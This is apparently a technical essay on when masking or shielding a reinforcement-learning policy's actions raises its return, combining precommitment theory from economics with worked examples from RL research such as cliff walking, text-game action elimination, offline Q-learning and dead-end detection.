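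V′ − V = π(b) · (V − u(b)) / (1 − π(b))

If the policy sometimes picks b and sometimes doesn't, every factor except V − u(b) is positive, so pruning b helps exactly when b is worse than the policy's current average. It doesn't matter whether b is bad in absolute terms or how far it falls short of the best action.

Suppose the main aisle is worth 10 on average, the side aisle is worth 8 every time, and a dead end is worth 0. The robot picks them with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so it earns 8.4 on average. Masking the dead end raises this to 8.4/0.9 = 9.33. Masking the side aisle also raises it, to 6/0.7 = 8.57, even though the side aisle is worth more than the dead end, which stays open. Masking the main aisle lowers it to 2.4/0.4 = 6.

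Whether masking an action helps depends on the policy as well as the action. A robot that picks all three aisles equally often has an average return of 6, and the side aisle returns more than that. Masking the side aisle would lower the robot's average to 5, because it would then choose the dead end half the time. The same mask helps a fairly good policy, and it has no effect on a perfect one, which would always take the main aisle.

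This makes the test hard to use as a general rule for trimming menus. Once the dead end is masked, the average is 9.33, and the side aisle is still below it. Masking the side aisle too leaves only the main aisle, worth 10. For any list of known values, as long as the remaining actions differ in value, at least one is below average, and removing it raises the average. The process stops only when all the remaining actions are equally good. A planner that knows what each action is worth on each occasion should choose the action directly, in which case the policy contributes nothing.

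Some restrictions replace the removed choice with a particular action instead of sharing out its probability. A more general rule covers both cases. Removing b changes the average by π(b) times the difference between what the policy does instead and u(b). Under a mask, "instead" means the renormalised average of the remaining actions. Under a shield with a fallback action f, the change is

V′ − V = π(b) · (u(f) − u(b))

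An override raises the return whenever the fallback is better than the action it replaces, even if b is above the policy's average. Replacing the side aisle with the main aisle raises the return from 8.4 to 9.0, while masking the side aisle raises it only to 8.57. Replacing the side aisle with the dead end lowers the return to 6.0. Masking works better for the dead end. It gives 9.33, while sending the robot down the side aisle instead gives 9.2, because the side aisle's return of 8 is less than the average of the two remaining aisles.

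The general rule also applies to a greedy policy. The formula with 1 − π(b) fails for such a policy when b is its top choice, because π(b) is then 1. In that case, masking b helps if the policy's next choice is better than b.

### The value of keeping an option

Strotz thought the real puzzle about precommitment was why people don't do more of it. His explanation was that people are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities, so they are willing to give something up to keep their options open. He called this consideration "of overwhelming importance". The pruning test leaves it out because it assigns each action one fixed value.

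With the forklift back in the example, the side aisle is worth 12 when clear and 4 when the forklift blocks it. The robot's camera can see the forklift, but the planner can't. The robot picks the main aisle, the side aisle and the dead end with probabilities 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 when the side aisle is clear, and 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 when it is blocked. The side aisle is still worth 8 on average, and the robot still takes it 30% of the time.

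| Aisles on the list | Side aisle clear | Side aisle blocked | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 10.00 | 8.40 | 9.20 |
| Main and dead end | 8.00 | 8.89 | 8.44 |
| Main and side | 11.11 | 9.33 | 10.22 |
| Main only | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| Main, plus side only when clear | 11.11 | 10.00 | 10.56 |

Masking the side aisle now loses about 0.76 on average, whereas before it gained 0.17. The mask still gains 0.49 in the blocked half of cases, but it loses 2 in the clear half. An engineer who put the averages into the pruning formula would have predicted a rise from 8.4 to 8.57.

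Multiplying the averages gives the wrong answer because the robot tends to take the side aisle when it is worth taking. The aisle's contribution to the return is the average of probability times worth, which equals the product of the two averages plus their covariance, or 0.3 × 8 + 0.8 = 3.2. The robot gains the extra 0.8 points by using its camera, which is why it earns 9.2 instead of 8.4 when unmasked. The aisle is clear on five out of six of the trips the robot chooses to make down it, so those trips are worth 10.67 on average. If the engineers had sent the robot down the aisle at random times, they would have measured an average worth of only 8.

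So when a mask doesn't depend on the state, an option is worth keeping only if its value varies with the state and the policy's choices follow that variation. If the robot chose with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 whatever its camera showed, masking the side aisle would again gain 0.17, however much the forklift moved.

The table also shows why the planner shouldn't take over completely. Leaving only the main aisle guarantees 10, but leaving both useful aisles gives 10.22, since the robot knows something that the planner doesn't. That ranking, with the combination better than either aisle alone, is the one that Set Betweenness excludes. Gul and Pesendorfer mention random temptation as another possible source of violations. For a softmax policy facing fixed values there are none among menus that don't overlap, because the value of a combined menu is just a weighted average of the values of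 its parts. Dekel and Lipman keep u fixed as well, so a planner in their model can never do better than committing to the single best action. Describing the warehouse takes their random chooser and Kreps's uncertain values together. (Finding the best list when the policy has private information is a harder problem in general, which economists study as delegation.)

A policy's randomness may be error, or it may be a response to something the planner can't observe, and the planner can't tell which from the choice frequencies alone. Take a softmax policy with temperature 1 and correct average values of 10 for the main aisle, 8 for the side aisle and 0 for a third option. It picks the main aisle about 88% of the time and the side aisle about 12%. If the randomness is error, the menu is worth 9.76, and masking the side aisle raises that to almost exactly 10. If the noise in each logit is instead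 a real, temporary change in what that option is worth, the policy always picks the best option available. The menu is then worth log Σ exp(u(a)) = 10.13, and the same mask lowers that to about 10.

Empirical economists usually treat the noise as real changes in value. In *Dynamic Logit With Choice Aversion*, Fudenberg and Strzalecki (2015) show that an agent in the standard discounted logit model always prefers to add items to a menu. They generalise the model with a parameter for "choice aversion", and at settings other than the standard one, the agent prefers to drop items whose expected value is below a threshold. The pruning test uses a similar threshold, but it comes from the policy's mistakes rather than a dislike of long menus.

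### Many decisions in a row

In a longer task, removing an action also changes which states the policy reaches later. The tool for this is the performance difference lemma, from Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. (*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) also credits Ronald Howard's work from 1960.) For any two policies π and π′ that start in the same state s₀,

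V^π′(s₀) − V^π(s₀) = 1/(1 − γ) · E[Adv^π(s,a)]

Here Adv^π(s,a) is the advantage of action a in state s under the old policy π. The expectation is over actions drawn from the new policy π′ and over states weighted by the discounted share of time π′ spends in each.

The proof takes the discounted sum of the old policy's advantages over an episode of π′. At each step, the advantage equals the reward, plus γ times the old policy's value at the next state, minus its value at the current state. In the sum, the old values cancel except for the one at the start, leaving the new policy's return minus V^π(s₀).

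Now let π′ be the old policy with a mask that removes the set R(s) in state s. One more fact is useful: the old policy's advantages, weighted by its own probabilities, add up to zero in every state. If the removed actions contributed a certain amount to that sum, the remaining ones contributed its negative. Renormalising divides by 1 − π(R|s), and the lemma becomes

V^π′(s₀) − V^π(s₀) = −1/(1 − γ) · E[ π(R|s)/(1 − π(R|s)) · Adv_R(s) ]

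where Adv_R(s) is the average advantage of the removed actions, weighted by how often the old policy picks each of them. Masking raises return if and only if this average is negative over the states that the masked policy visits, with each state weighted by π(R|s)/(1 − π(R|s)). With a single state and a single removed action, this is the pruning test again.

The weight is the odds that the policy would have picked a removed action. If it would have picked one 10% of the time, the weight is 1/9, and at 90% it is 9. A mask therefore has its largest effects when it removes actions the policy usually picks, and the policy must then choose among actions it rarely takes.

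The identity weights the old policy's advantages by the new policy's visits. Logs from before the mask supply the advantages, but they reflect the old policy's visits, and using those instead can give the change in return the wrong sign. Suppose a robot meets two junctions and there is no discounting. At the first, it goes forward 90% of the time, which ends the run with a return of 8, and otherwise turns left toward the second. There it goes forward for a return of 20 or left for a return of 0, with equal probability. Its expected return from the start is 8.2. Going forward therefore has an advantage of −0.2 at the first junction and +10 at the second.

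If the engineers mask "forward" at both junctions, the robot turns left twice and its return falls from 8.2 to 0. The loss is 9 × (−0.2) = −1.8 from the first junction plus 1 × 10 = 10 from the second, which the masked robot reaches every time. If the engineers used the old policy's visits instead, they would multiply the second term by 0.1, because only a tenth of that policy's runs reach the second junction. The calculated loss would then be −0.8, which would seem to favor the mask.

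Kakade and Langford studied this mismatch in order to improve a policy in small, safe steps. They mix the old policy with a new one, following the new one with probability α at each step. When the new policy looks better on the old policy's states, the guaranteed gain is a term proportional to α minus a penalty that grows roughly with α². In that case a small enough α always helps, but switching fully to the new policy may not. At the two junctions, the return with the mask active on a random fraction α of moves is (1 − α)(8.2 + 9α). It peaks at about 8.22, when α is a little over 4%, and above roughly 9% it is lower than with no mask. An improvement from masking a few moves therefore doesn't show that the mask should run all the time.

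With a fallback action f(s) the condition is simpler:

V^π′(s₀) − V^π(s₀) = 1/(1 − γ) · E[ π(R|s) · (Q^π(s,f) − Q_R(s)) ]

Here Q_R(s) is the average value of the removed actions, weighted by the policy's choices. The weight is now the probability of an override, and the formula still works when that probability is 1. On the loading dock, the greedy robot always picks "forward". Under its old policy, "stop" is worth 0.9 × (−100) = −90, since the robot would drive off one step later, so each override gains 10 points. The shielded robot stays in the square forever, and with γ = 0.9 its discounted visits add up to 10, so the return rises by 100, from −100 to 0. The test compares a restriction with no restriction, so a shield can pass it even if it leaves the robot stuck in place.

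### A policy feels no temptation

In Gul and Pesendorfer's theory of cravings, the hamburger does harm even when nobody orders it, because resisting it takes effort. A robot doesn't suffer as it passes the dead end. Other theories of small menus also count harm from options that the chooser turns down. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) lists protection from regret as another reason for commitment and adds one of its own, scrutiny with the benefit of hindsight. None of these harms affects the robot's return unless somebody includes it in the reward.

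Dekel and Lipman's Theorem 1 shows that every ranking of menus that comes from the Gul–Pesendorfer formula also comes from a random Strotz model, which has no penalty for resisting temptation. The proof keeps the same u and v and has the later self maximise v + θu, with θ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. At θ = 0 the later self maximises only the temptation utility v, and a higher θ gives more weight to the planner's utility u. If m(θ) is the highest value of v + θu on the menu, its rate of change at each θ is the u of the action chosen there. The average u over all θ is therefore m(1) − m(0), which is max(u + v) − max v.

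At lunch, the vegetarian dish scores 10θ and the hamburger scores 3 + 4θ, so she chooses the vegetarian dish whenever θ is above one half. That happens half the time, so her meal is worth 10 half the time and 4 otherwise, which averages 7, the same as before. In one account she always resists the hamburger, which lowers her payoff by 3. In the other, her choice is random and she gives in half the time. Under both accounts, the vegetarian restaurant is better by the same amount. Only the random account makes sense for a learned policy, and it is enough to show what a smaller action set is worth.

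The two accounts can be distinguished if someone also observes what the chooser picks. Dekel and Lipman show that if the two kinds of chooser make the same choices from every menu and have the same u, the one with self-control costs wants commitment more. A woman who always orders the vegetarian dish might still pay to keep hamburgers off the menu. A planner has no such reason to mask an action that the policy never picks, and the pruning formula gives a change of zero when π(b) = 0. Evidence that people pay for commitment is therefore an unreliable guide to a mask's value, because they may be paying partly to avoid an effort that software doesn't make.

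Economists' two-part models of the person are closer to the engineering arrangement. Thaler and Shefrin's planner can restrain the doer by willpower or by rules, and Fudenberg and Levine (2006) develop a more general and precise version in *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control*. In each period, a patient long-run self can first change the preferences of a short-run self, at some loss of utility to both, and the short-run self then acts. The two selves agree about the current period, but only the long-run self cares about later ones.

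The long-run self can also limit future options in advance, which is easier. Today's short-run self doesn't care about the future, so getting it to accept the limits takes almost no self-control. In the savings example, a person with all her wealth at hand saves less than she would if self-control were effortless. If the money is in a bank, and the self that withdraws cash isn't the self that later spends it, she saves exactly as much as she would if self-control were effortless, because the withdrawal limits what the spending self can do. Limiting the cash resembles masking a policy, while changing the short-run self's preferences resembles retraining it. But cash that arrives unexpectedly bypasses the bank, and if the amount is small enough she spends all of it, much as a policy can misuse an action that nobody thought to mask.

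The basic version of this model satisfies Gul and Pesendorfer's axioms, so Theorem 1 also covers it. Dekel and Lipman also rewrite a version in which self-control gets harder as the menu gets more tempting. In that version, the most tempting item changes the odds of giving in to any of the others. Removing it improves the choice among the remaining items, so simply renormalising their original probabilities would underestimate the benefit. The softmax mask can't have this effect if the logits are fixed, but it could if the policy reads its list of options before computing them.

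Fudenberg and Levine (2012) found in *Timing and Self-Control* that when the short-run self, or doer, cares only about the current period, the model's predictions depend too heavily on how the modeller divides up time. Even inserting extra periods in which nothing happens changes them. The problem goes away if the short-run self looks a little way ahead. A robot that learned to pursue only its next reward would raise the same issue. If its controller acts ten times a second, it looks a tenth of a second ahead, and doubling the rate halves that, although the dock and the parcels are the same.

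## Policies that share the planner's goal but make mistakes

Masking an action helps if the action is worse than the policy's average choice (the pruning test). How much it helps depends on why the policy picks bad actions. A policy with the same goal as the planner may pick them because it explores at random, its estimates are noisy, or its training never covered their consequences. The same mask can recover all of the loss from one cause and almost none from another.

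### Random exploration beside a cliff

The standard example of harm from exploration is a walk along a cliff in Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The grid has four rows and twelve columns. An agent starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the bottom right corner, and the ten squares between them are the cliff. In R Documentation's *Cliff Walking Gridworld MDP*, the agent loses 1 point for every move and 100 points for a fall, which also puts it back at the start. There is no discounting, and the episode ends only when the agent reaches the goal.

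The shortest path takes 13 moves: one up, eleven right and one down. Moving right from the start is fatal, as is moving down from any of the ten squares above the cliff, so eleven squares on the path each have one fatal move out of four. An ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 moves at random one time in ten, so it has a 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025 chance of falling at each of these squares. Its chance of falling on any one attempt is 1 − 0.975¹¹, or about 24%. On average it falls 0.32 times for every time it reaches the goal, losing about 32 points, compared with the 13 points it loses for the moves on the shortest path.

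A mask that bars only the eleven fatal moves removes this loss. The agent can still take the shortest path, which uses none of those moves. It still explores, but a stray move now wastes only a step or two.

Engineers might prefer a wider margin and bar the ten squares beside the cliff. The shortest path then runs along the row above those squares and takes 15 moves. A policy that never makes a mistake loses 2 points for no benefit. An exploring policy also does worse than under the narrow mask, which already prevents every fall. The wider mask makes sense if something can go wrong after the policy has chosen a move. If the agent's wheels slipped toward the cliff on one move in forty, the mask couldn't prevent the slips, but keeping the agent a row away would save most of the 32 points and add only two steps.

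Some learners find the detour by themselves. Sarsa, a method for learning action values, scores each move by what the agent really does next, including its exploration, so it learns to walk further from the cliff. Q-learning, the most common such method, scores each move as if the best moves will follow it, so it learns the path along the edge and keeps falling off while it explores. Sarsa therefore collects more reward during training. The narrow mask does better than either, since the agent can take the short path without the risk of falling. This benefit depends on ε, and it disappears if the engineers turn exploration off after training and the learned values are right.

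### Noisy values

A policy that doesn't explore can still choose badly if its value estimates are noisy. Suppose it picks the higher of two estimates. One action is truly better by d, and each estimate has an independent Gaussian error with standard deviation σ. The policy picks the worse action if that action's error exceeds the other's by more than d. The difference between the two errors has standard deviation σ√2, so the expected loss is

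d · Φ(−d / (σ√2))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This is also what the planner gains by masking the worse action.

| True gap d | Chance of picking the worse action | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1σ | 47% | 0.05σ |
| 0.5σ | 36% | 0.18σ |
| 1.06σ | 23% | 0.24σ |
| 2σ | 8% | 0.16σ |
| 3σ | 1.7% | 0.05σ |
| 4σ | 0.2% | 0.01σ |

The loss is small when the actions are nearly equal in value, because choosing the wrong one does little harm, and when they are far apart, because the policy rarely chooses the wrong one. It peaks at a gap of about 1.06σ. A mask therefore helps most when it removes plausible mistakes, although masks are usually used to prevent disasters. On the loading dock, "left" is worth 9, "right" 7.29 and "forward" −100. If the policy's estimates have σ = 2, masking the harmless detour to the right gains about 0.47 in a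 choice between left and right. Masking "forward", which leads to the drop, gains practically nothing, because an error large enough to make it look attractive would be more than fifty standard deviations.

The case for masking the drop is that real errors aren't Gaussian. The robot that remembered a ramp had an estimate that was wrong by 110, which ordinary noise would not produce. If one edge square in a hundred has such a stale value, the average loss is more than a point per visit, and masking the drop prevents all of it. A mask against disasters therefore protects against rare, gross errors, and engineers can learn very little about how useful it is from the errors they measure on an ordinary day.

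The planner is also most likely to misjudge plausible mistakes. Suppose its estimates are independent of the policy's but equally noisy, and it bars whichever of the two actions looks worse. It then bars the better action as often as the policy would have rejected it, so the expected loss doesn't change. If the actions' true values differ by σ, the standard deviation of the noise in each estimate, the loss is 0.24σ. Averaging the two sets of estimates would reduce it to 0.16σ, so a planner that is no better informed than the policy should share its estimates rather than impose a mask.

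### Long lists of poor actions

With many actions, mistakes that are individually rare can add up. Take a softmax policy with one good action and n poor ones, each worse by 5τ, where τ is the temperature. The policy picks some poor action with probability

n·e⁻⁵ / (1 + n·e⁻⁵)

With 10 poor actions, the policy chooses one of them 6% of the time, and the expected loss is about 0.3τ. With 100, the figures are 40% and 2.0τ. With 1,000, they are 87% and 4.4τ, even though the policy correctly rates each poor action as bad.

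Greedy policies with noisy value estimates have the same problem, because a longer list of actions gives more chances for a large overestimate. An action whose true value is 3σ below the best gets a higher estimate than the best only 1.7% of the time, but with a thousand such actions, one of them has the highest estimate more than half the time.

A mask has to be broad to help here. Removing one of the softmax policy's thousand poor actions gains about 0.0006τ, while removing 990 of them gains 4τ. Listing that many actions by hand for every state is laborious, so researchers have tried to learn such masks.

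Zork, a text adventure from the late 1970s, is a natural test for action masks because the player types commands and most commands make no sense in most places. In *Learn What Not to Learn*, Zahavy, Haroush and colleagues (2018) trained a second network, the "action elimination network", alongside the one that learns action values. It predicts which commands the game will reject, and it learns from the game's replies, such as "you cannot take that".

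The replies are useful because they are immediate. A rejected command returns no reward and leaves the player in the same place, so it only delays the player by one step. This lowers the return by a fraction 1 − γ of the state's value, or 1% when γ = 0.99. To detect that gap from rewards alone, a learner needs a number of samples that grows with 1/(1 − γ)⁵. Ignoring constants, that is ten billion for γ = 0.99, though only 3,125 for the γ = 0.8 that Zahavy and colleagues used to train their Zork agent. With the game's replies, a learner can identify an invalid command after one or a few attempts. The elimination network therefore gets better information than the value network about which commands are invalid, and a mask needs this advantage to be useful.

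The rule for removing a command allows for uncertainty in the program's predictions. The program predicts the rejection signal, which is 1 for a rejected command and 0 otherwise, and subtracts a margin that shrinks as the agent gains experience with that command. It removes the command only if the result is above 0.6, so commands the agent has hardly tried stay on the list. If the signal is a linear function of the features the program uses, then with high probability the rule never removes a valid command, and Q-learning on the remaining commands finds their correct values. The number of times the agent tries a bad command grows only logarithmically. Features from a neural network meet the linearity condition only approximately.

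In a smaller task built from the game, where the player must find a troll, the elimination agent had 215 commands. It did much better than an ordinary deep Q-network (DQN) and about as well as an agent that started with a hand-picked list of 35. On a simpler quest for a jewelled egg, it beat the DQN only in the setting with the longer command list and short episodes, and matched it in the other two. In a separate grid world, elimination helped until the signal was almost completely random.

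For the full game, which is worth 350 points, Zahavy and colleagues reported the best score in each run, averaged over runs.

| Commands on the list | After 1 million steps | After 2 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| 131, from a tutorial for solving the game | 39 | 44 |
| 1,227, mostly verb and object pairs | 16 | 16 |

Both rows use the elimination network. It beat an ordinary DQN in the full game, but the difference between the rows suggests that it provided only part of the benefit of a good list. The 131 commands are themselves a mask, handwritten by someone who knew the solution.

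Other changes to the agent can matter as much as eliminating actions. In *Comprehensible Context-driven Text Game Playing*, Yin and May (2019) trained an agent that reached a stable 40 points within a million steps without eliminating any actions. They used 130 commands from an expert's log, a better text encoding, and a replay scheme that favoured surprising experiences. They also subtracted one point from the reward when the game rejected a command. Their agent therefore had similar information to Zahavy and colleagues' agent, but as a penalty rather than a restriction on its actions, and it did about as well.

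Jain, Fedus and colleagues tested learned masks more directly in *Algorithmic Improvements for Deep Reinforcement Learning applied to Interactive Fiction* (2019). They built seven cooking games of increasing difficulty, with 8 to 295 commands, and trained a classifier to predict which commands would change the state of the game. Masking with this classifier improved the final result only on the easiest game. The agent learned faster when they gave it the true list of state-changing commands instead. The learned mask helped, mainly on the first three games, once they also gave the agent separate value estimates for each stage of the game. On Zork, an agent with those separate estimates matched Zahavy and colleagues' score in about half the training steps.

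Jain and colleagues' definition also shows how a sensible rule can remove a useful command. They call a command inadmissible if it can't change the state of the game. "Look" can't, but it tells a player who sees only the latest text where she is. Their agent had to issue it every 20 steps, whatever it would otherwise have chosen.

### Inflated estimates

Q-learning sets the value of an action to the reward plus γ times the highest estimate in the next state. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, showed that this inflates the values even if every estimate is right on average, because the maximum tends to select estimates that happen to be too high. If the next state has n equally good actions, and each estimate has an independent error spread evenly between −w and w, a single update is too high by an average of

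γ · w · (n − 1)/(n + 1)

With γ = 0.9, w = 0.1 and five actions, the inflation is 0.06, which can reverse the order of two squares on the way to a goal. If reaching the goal is worth 1, the right moves ten and eleven steps away from it have values of 0.9⁹ = 0.387 and 0.9¹⁰ = 0.349, which differ by 0.039. An inflation of 0.06 on the farther square alone would make it look better than the nearer one, and the agent could turn around. With two actions the inflation falls to 0.03, which is too little to reverse the order.

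Thrun and Schwartz calculate that on a path of 60 moves, with five actions available at each step, Q-learning should fail once the errors exceed about 0.0094. With two actions, it can tolerate errors twice as large. But a mask helps in this way only if it removes actions that compete for the top estimate. Removing a clearly bad action doesn't reduce the inflation, because its estimate never comes close to the best. Thrun and Schwartz expect the most inflation in navigation, where several moves are often about equally good, and less in board games, where few are. In navigation, a planner can therefore choose fairly arbitrarily which of several near-equal moves to remove, since it loses little by removing any one of them.

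They also trained a simulated robot with five moves to find its way around an obstacle. With the best of the six function approximators they tried, learning failed completely at γ = 0.98. One of the weaker approximators often produced values that were too high by 10 or more, although nothing in the task could be worth more than 1. (Double Q-learning, a later remedy, chooses the action with one set of estimates and reads its value from another, which removes much of the inflation without shortening the list.)

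An inflated value does not necessarily lead to a bad choice. If every action's estimate in a state is too high by 50, a greedy policy still chooses the same action. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect in people who rank projects by estimated value and are then disappointed by the one they pick. If three projects are all worth zero and the estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85, so whoever picks that project will be disappointed by 0.85 on average, even though no other choice would have been better.

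Smith and Winkler's 2007 *Correction to* the paper, which replaces the results of a faulty simulation, gives figures for other gaps between the projects.

| Gap between neighbouring true values | Expected disappointment | Chance of picking the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

As the gap grows from 0 to 1, disappointment falls, but the loss from choosing badly rises from zero to at least 0.27, because 27% of choices are now wrong and each loses at least 1. An engineer who placed masks by looking for overestimated values would start with the states where all the actions are equally good and a mask gains nothing.

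The curse can also affect her own choice of mask. Suppose she tries twenty masks that have no effect, and measures each one's change in return with a standard error of 1. On average, the one that measures best will seem to raise return by almost 1.9 points. She can avoid this error by measuring that mask again on fresh episodes.

### Actions missing from the data

A learner that can act corrects some overestimates by trying the actions involved. In offline reinforcement learning, the policy trains on a fixed log of someone else's behaviour, so nothing corrects its estimates for actions that aren't in the log. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) calls the resulting mistake extrapolation error. The learner's targets include estimates for state-action pairs missing from the data, and taking the maximum favours the highest of these estimates.

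Suppose the dock's engineers train the robot on logs of human drivers. In the edge squares, the drivers went left 60% of the time and right 40%, and never forward. Everywhere else, driving forward was usually a good idea. The network may well generalize from those squares to the edge and assign "forward" a value of 12 there, in which case a greedy robot drives off the dock.

Batch-constrained Q-learning, the method that the 2018 paper proposes, restricts the policy to actions that resemble those in the data. In the version for lists of actions, a second network G estimates how likely the logged behaviour was to choose each action. An action a stays available in state s only if

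G(a|s) / max G(b|s) > c

where the maximum is over all actions b and c is a threshold between 0 and 1. This is a mask, and the planner needs no map to compute it. With c = 0.3, "right" stays on the robot's list, because 0.4/0.6 = 0.67, and "forward" doesn't. At c = 0 the method turns into ordinary Q-learning, more or less, and as c approaches 1 it imitates the drivers' most common choice.

A mask like this removes actions the drivers rarely took, even if they are good. If the drivers had gone right 90% of the time out of habit and left only 10%, the ratio for "left" would be 0.11. The mask would then remove the best move and limit the robot to 7.29 instead of 9. This is less likely when the drivers are competent, but then the robot also has less to improve on.

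The restriction helped in early tests. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) compared methods on several Atari games, using data from a single partly trained policy. Most existing algorithms did worse than the policy that produced the data. Batch-constrained Q-learning did best, and the strongest methods generally had value estimates that stayed stable.

Instability matters because repeated updates can make errors grow. Suppose all rewards are zero, so every true value is zero, and the network generalises in such a way that raising its estimate for a logged action by 1 raises its estimate for an untried action in the next state by 1.2. With γ = 0.9, each round of updates multiplies the error by 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, so an initial error of 0.01 grows to about 22 after a hundred rounds, without any new data. If a mask removes the untried action from the maximum, and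 the estimates for the remaining actions rise by no more than 1, the error instead shrinks by at least a tenth each round. But the mask has to apply when the program computes its targets. If it applies only when the robot moves, it prevents the bad move, but the value estimates keep growing.

Many successors to batch-constrained Q-learning replaced its hard list of allowed actions with softer constraints. Conservative Q-learning, for instance, lowers the value estimates of actions that are rare in the data, and other methods penalize departures from the logged behaviour. They still follow the principle that a policy shouldn't rely on value estimates it can't check. Under a soft penalty, however, the policy can still choose a rare action if its estimated value is high enough. This helps if the estimate is right, but otherwise the policy can again choose an action because its value is overestimated.

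### States with no way back

Sometimes the harm from a mistake comes long after the mistake. In *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues (2019) call a state a dead end if the agent will reach a bad ending whatever it does, perhaps after many more moves. The water tank whose valve has just opened at 94 litres isn't quite a dead end, since it overflows only in the worst case.

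Dead ends are especially harmful when the reward is far away, which Fatemi and colleagues call the bridge effect. On a narrow bridge where one move in four leads over the side, an agent that moves at random survives 20 moves with probability 0.75²⁰, or about one in 315. It needs far more than 20 moves to cross because it also wanders back and forth, so it hardly ever reaches the reward on the other side. Masking the fatal moves makes this an ordinary, if slow, search. On the cliff walk the mask saved about 32 points per completed walk, but here it can determine whether the agent learns anything at all.

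Fatemi and colleagues learn the restriction from experience. Alongside the ordinary values, the program learns an auxiliary value Q_D that is −1 for reaching a bad ending and 0 for everything else, with no discounting. Q_D(s,a) is then minus the lowest achievable chance of ending badly after taking action a. The program caps the exploration policy at

π(a|s) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s,a)

If a move is certain to lead to a dead end, its cap is zero, so the cap acts as a mask. If the risk is 30%, the agent may take the move at most 70% of the time. The cap works with any exploration rule, but it is loose for intermediate risks. If a move has a 50% risk, the agent may still take it half the time, so that move alone can add a 25% risk of a dead end at a single step.

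As with the water tank, a restriction has to block the action that makes the disaster unavoidable, which may not be the last action before it. In *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022) store each catastrophic pair of state and action in a table and never allow it again. Several agents can share the table, so each mistake needs to happen only once among them. In a toy environment, adding the table to a learning algorithm (PPO) raised the average return and reduced the number of catastrophes. But the method needs a way to identify the action that made the catastrophe unavoidable, such as a simulator that can run backward from the accident.

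Without such a label, the agent has to infer dead ends from its learned values, which also contain errors. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021) illustrates this with a small grid of "life gates" and "death gates".

In the *Medical Dead-ends* example, training stopped before the values had converged. As a result, one safe corner of the grid looked like a dead end according to the recovery values, and some real dead ends looked safe. The remedy is to learn two sets of values, one for the chance of dying and one for the chance of recovering, and to flag a state only if both look bad. This reduces false alarms but misses more real dead ends.

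Some lookahead shields judge a state by what the task policy would do next, which can also cause false alarms. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) instead uses the risk under the safest possible behaviour. A safe state then scores exactly zero, while a dead end scores at least γ_safe^(H−1), where H is the longest time a failure can take to occur and γ_safe is the discount on future failures. If H = 10 and γ_safe = 0.95, a dead end scores at least 0.63, so a threshold between 0 and 0.63 leaves some room for estimation error.

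Recovery RL, an older method, uses the task policy's own risk to determine when a backup policy takes over. The backup policy can therefore take over even in a safe state, so the task policy gets little of the practice that would have lowered that risk.

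## Policies that are short-sighted or want something else

A policy can estimate every value correctly and still choose badly by the planner's standard, because it is maximising a different objective. Less noise or more training data won't correct this, and may only make the policy better at pursuing that objective.

The simplest case is a policy that discounts the future more heavily than the planner does. Suppose a warehouse robot can take a small job that gives a reward of 4 on the next step or a large one that gives 10 after five steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the planner values these at 3.96 and 9.51. The robot learned with a factor of 0.7, so it values them at 2.80 and 1.68 and takes the small job. If the planner masks the small job, the robot takes the large one, and the planner gains 5.55.

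This robot is at least consistent. Each extra step of delay multiplies both values by 0.7, so it prefers the small job however long the delay. An agent with present bias changes its mind because it applies one extra discount, β, to everything after the current step. A sacrifice it was willing to make next week therefore looks larger once next week comes.

### Present bias in a task graph

Kleinberg and Oren (2014), in *Time-Inconsistent Planning*, represent a task as a graph. Each node is a stage of progress, each arrow is an action with a cost, and a reward r waits at the goal. No route returns to an earlier node. At each node, the agent prices every route to the goal as

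(cost of the next action) + β · (cost of all later actions)

The reward also lies in the future, so the agent values it at βr. If every route's perceived cost exceeds βr, the agent quits. Otherwise it takes the first action on the route with the lowest perceived cost, then recalculates at the next node, where it may switch routes.

In their example, a student has three weeks to finish two small projects. A week costs her 1 if she does no project, 4 if she does one and 9 if she does both. Passing the course is worth 16, which her β of ½ reduces to 8, so she quits whenever the remaining cost looks larger than 8.

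| When she decides | Plan | How much it seems to cost |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | One project now, one later | 4 + ½(1 + 4) = 6.5 |
| Week 1 | Nothing now, then one project a week | 1 + ½(4 + 4) = 5 |
| Week 2 | One project now, one next week | 4 + ½ · 4 = 6 |
| Week 2 | Nothing now, both next week | 1 + ½ · 9 = 5.5 |
| Week 3 | Both projects now | 9 |

She postpones in the first and second weeks and drops out in the third because 9 is more than 8. Her return is −2, the cost of attending for two weeks.

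The instructor can prevent this by requiring the first project by the end of week two. The deadline deletes the node for "two weeks gone, nothing finished" from the graph, which amounts to masking "do nothing" in the second week. In week two, the best remaining plan seems to the student to cost 6, so the student does one project in each of the last two weeks and ends with a return of 16 − 9 = 7.

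Deleting options can't always get an agent to finish a task. Suppose the only route to a reward of 7 is an action that costs 1 followed by one that costs 4. An agent with β = ½ halves later costs and rewards, so it starts, because 1 + 2 is less than 3.5, and then quits, because 4 is more than 3.5. The only useful mask stops it from starting, which raises its return from −1 to 0, whereas finishing would have given 2. Redesigning the task works better here. Kleinberg and Oren derive how to divide a fixed amount of work so that agents with the widest range of β finish it. For this task, the steps should cost about 1.74 and 3.26, and an agent with β = ½ then completes both.

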